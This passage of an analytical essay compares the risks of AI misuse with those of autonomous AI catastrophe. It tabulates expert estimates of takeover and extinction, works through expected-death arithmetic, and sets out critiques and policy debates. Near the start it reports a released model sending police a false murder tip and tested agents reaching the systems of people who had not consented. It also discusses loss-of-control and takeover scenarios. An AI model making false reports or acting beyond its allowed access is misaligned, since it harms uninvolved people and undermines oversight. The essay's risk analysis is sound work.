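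That describes the attack on Hugging Face reasonably well, but not every incident. The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a released model, outside any hacking test. The comparison with test flights also has a weakness, because a prototype aircraft that crashes into a house still does harm, and agents under test have repeatedly reached the systems of people who never agreed to take part.

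The paper also argues that the debate pays too much attention to extinction. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions. The same study found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing huge amounts of powerful greenhouse gases. The paper questions why AI could build hidden factories for gases but not for warheads. Its broader point is sound, since a disaster that leaves survivors can still be worth almost any effort to prevent.

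### What do the experts' numbers measure?

The estimates that attracted attention in September 2026 came from individuals. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Christiano's estimates are older, and Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) quotes one from an interview that year.

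| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover in which many or most people die | 10–20% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast and easily as they can | About 50% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | More than 10% |
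| Hinton | September 2026 | Human extinction through AI | 10% "not unreasonable" |

Christiano's 10% and 50% figures don't show that his estimate rose, because the lower one required many deaths and the higher one assumes that developers take no extra care. His two September figures, 4% for one year and 15% for three, are easier to compare. A constant risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so 15% implies that he expected the risk to rise to about 6% a year in the second and third years.

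Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are no basis for ranking misuse against autonomous harm, because extinction through AI could result from either. It would include, for example, everyone dying from a virus if terrorists used AI to design it. Christiano's numbers are more useful for this comparison because he defines a takeover by what the AI systems are pursuing, but he gives no matching figure for misuse.

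Other critics of AI dispute more than the size of these figures. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks AI could increase grave dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible way for humanity to die out in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the real objection is to the framing. Journalists treat people in the industry as the natural authorities on its dangers, and claiming that one's own product could end the world also advertises its power. This is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but not a reason to think the estimates are wrong. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

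### Multiplying chances by deaths

A common way to compare a likely disaster with an unlikely catastrophe is to multiply the chance of each by the number of deaths. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a misuse disaster that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 a year (0.1 × 10,000). A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would have the same expected number of deaths if its yearly chance were 1 in 8 million (1,000 / 8,000,000,000).

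| Event | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse disaster | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 1 billion | 8 billion | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 8 million | 8 billion | 1,000 |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 8 billion | 800,000 |
| Catastrophe | 4% | 8 billion | 320 million |

The last row uses Christiano's estimate for one year and adds an assumption he does not make, that loss of control kills everyone. Someone who thought his estimate had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and that there was otherwise no risk, would still get 320,000 expected deaths a year, 320 times as many as from the misuse disaster.

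This arithmetic favours rare extremes because the number of deaths is so large that it outweighs almost any small probability. The result then depends almost entirely on the probability, which is the number people know least about. No evidence available today could distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in a billion from one of 1 in 10,000, yet the catastrophe looks trivial beside the misuse disaster at the lower risk and 800 times as bad at the higher one.

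The calculation shows only that extreme events of either kind could matter more than all the frauds and hacked servers combined. It does not show that autonomous AI is the greater danger, because misuse has extremes too. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, small groups who want humanity dead rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds until they have removed every flaw from the plan. If such an attack were more likely than a takeover, the same arithmetic would make misuse the bigger worry.

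Narayanan and Kapoor reject this approach. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record or precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ tenfold or more. The effects of policy are just as uncertain. A restriction might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make one more likely by concentrating AI in a few companies. Some people also consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives, and a calculation that includes infinities can justify anything.

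They also object on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as guesses about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the numbers is convincing, and Christiano accepts much of it. It applies to misuse as well, since there is no record of AI-assisted disasters with 10,000 deaths from which to calculate a 10% chance. But Narayanan and Kapoor also make an informal estimate of how likely a catastrophe is when they call systemic risks far more important than catastrophic ones. And people like Christiano do not rely on tiny probabilities. A 15% chance of a takeover within three years would be worth taking seriously even without astronomical stakes, so the disagreement is over whether 15% is anywhere near right.

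Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that remain useful if their assumptions prove wrong. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early-warning systems help against both misuse and misalignment, so the case for them doesn't depend on which is worse. The ranking matters when remedies conflict, as they do over open-weight models. These models spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but they would also make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging open models while preparing to change course.

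### How views on speed and harm combine

Narayanan and Kapoor's work most naturally combines the view that AI will spread slowly with a focus on human misconduct. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan says that the same bottlenecks will delay AI's good and bad effects. The Breakthrough Journal's writers have a similar outlook, stressing how technologies spread in the real world and expecting new risks to look much like old ones.

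Christiano fears that rapid AI progress could lead to a takeover, but his argument hardly depends on how fast ordinary firms adopt AI. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's worry that developers will lose control during rapid improvements that lead to superintelligence. This could happen before any customer had used the systems. Christiano also fears that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, somebody would steal it. Holding a system back to prevent a takeover could therefore lead to misuse, unless laboratories first became much more secure.

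Other writers expect slow economic change but still fear a catastrophe. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to be recognisable in 2035, but it calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. These views are consistent because a biological attack does not require thousands of firms to reorganise their work.

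Opinions about harm do not reliably predict opinions about policy either. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is about to join the Harvard Kennedy School, is relatively unworried about extinction from rogue superintelligence. He worries more about a handful of companies holding extremely powerful AI while the public grows weaker. Yet he told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he supports pausing AI development, a policy people usually associate with fear of an AI takeover. He would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because those creators are who he worries about.
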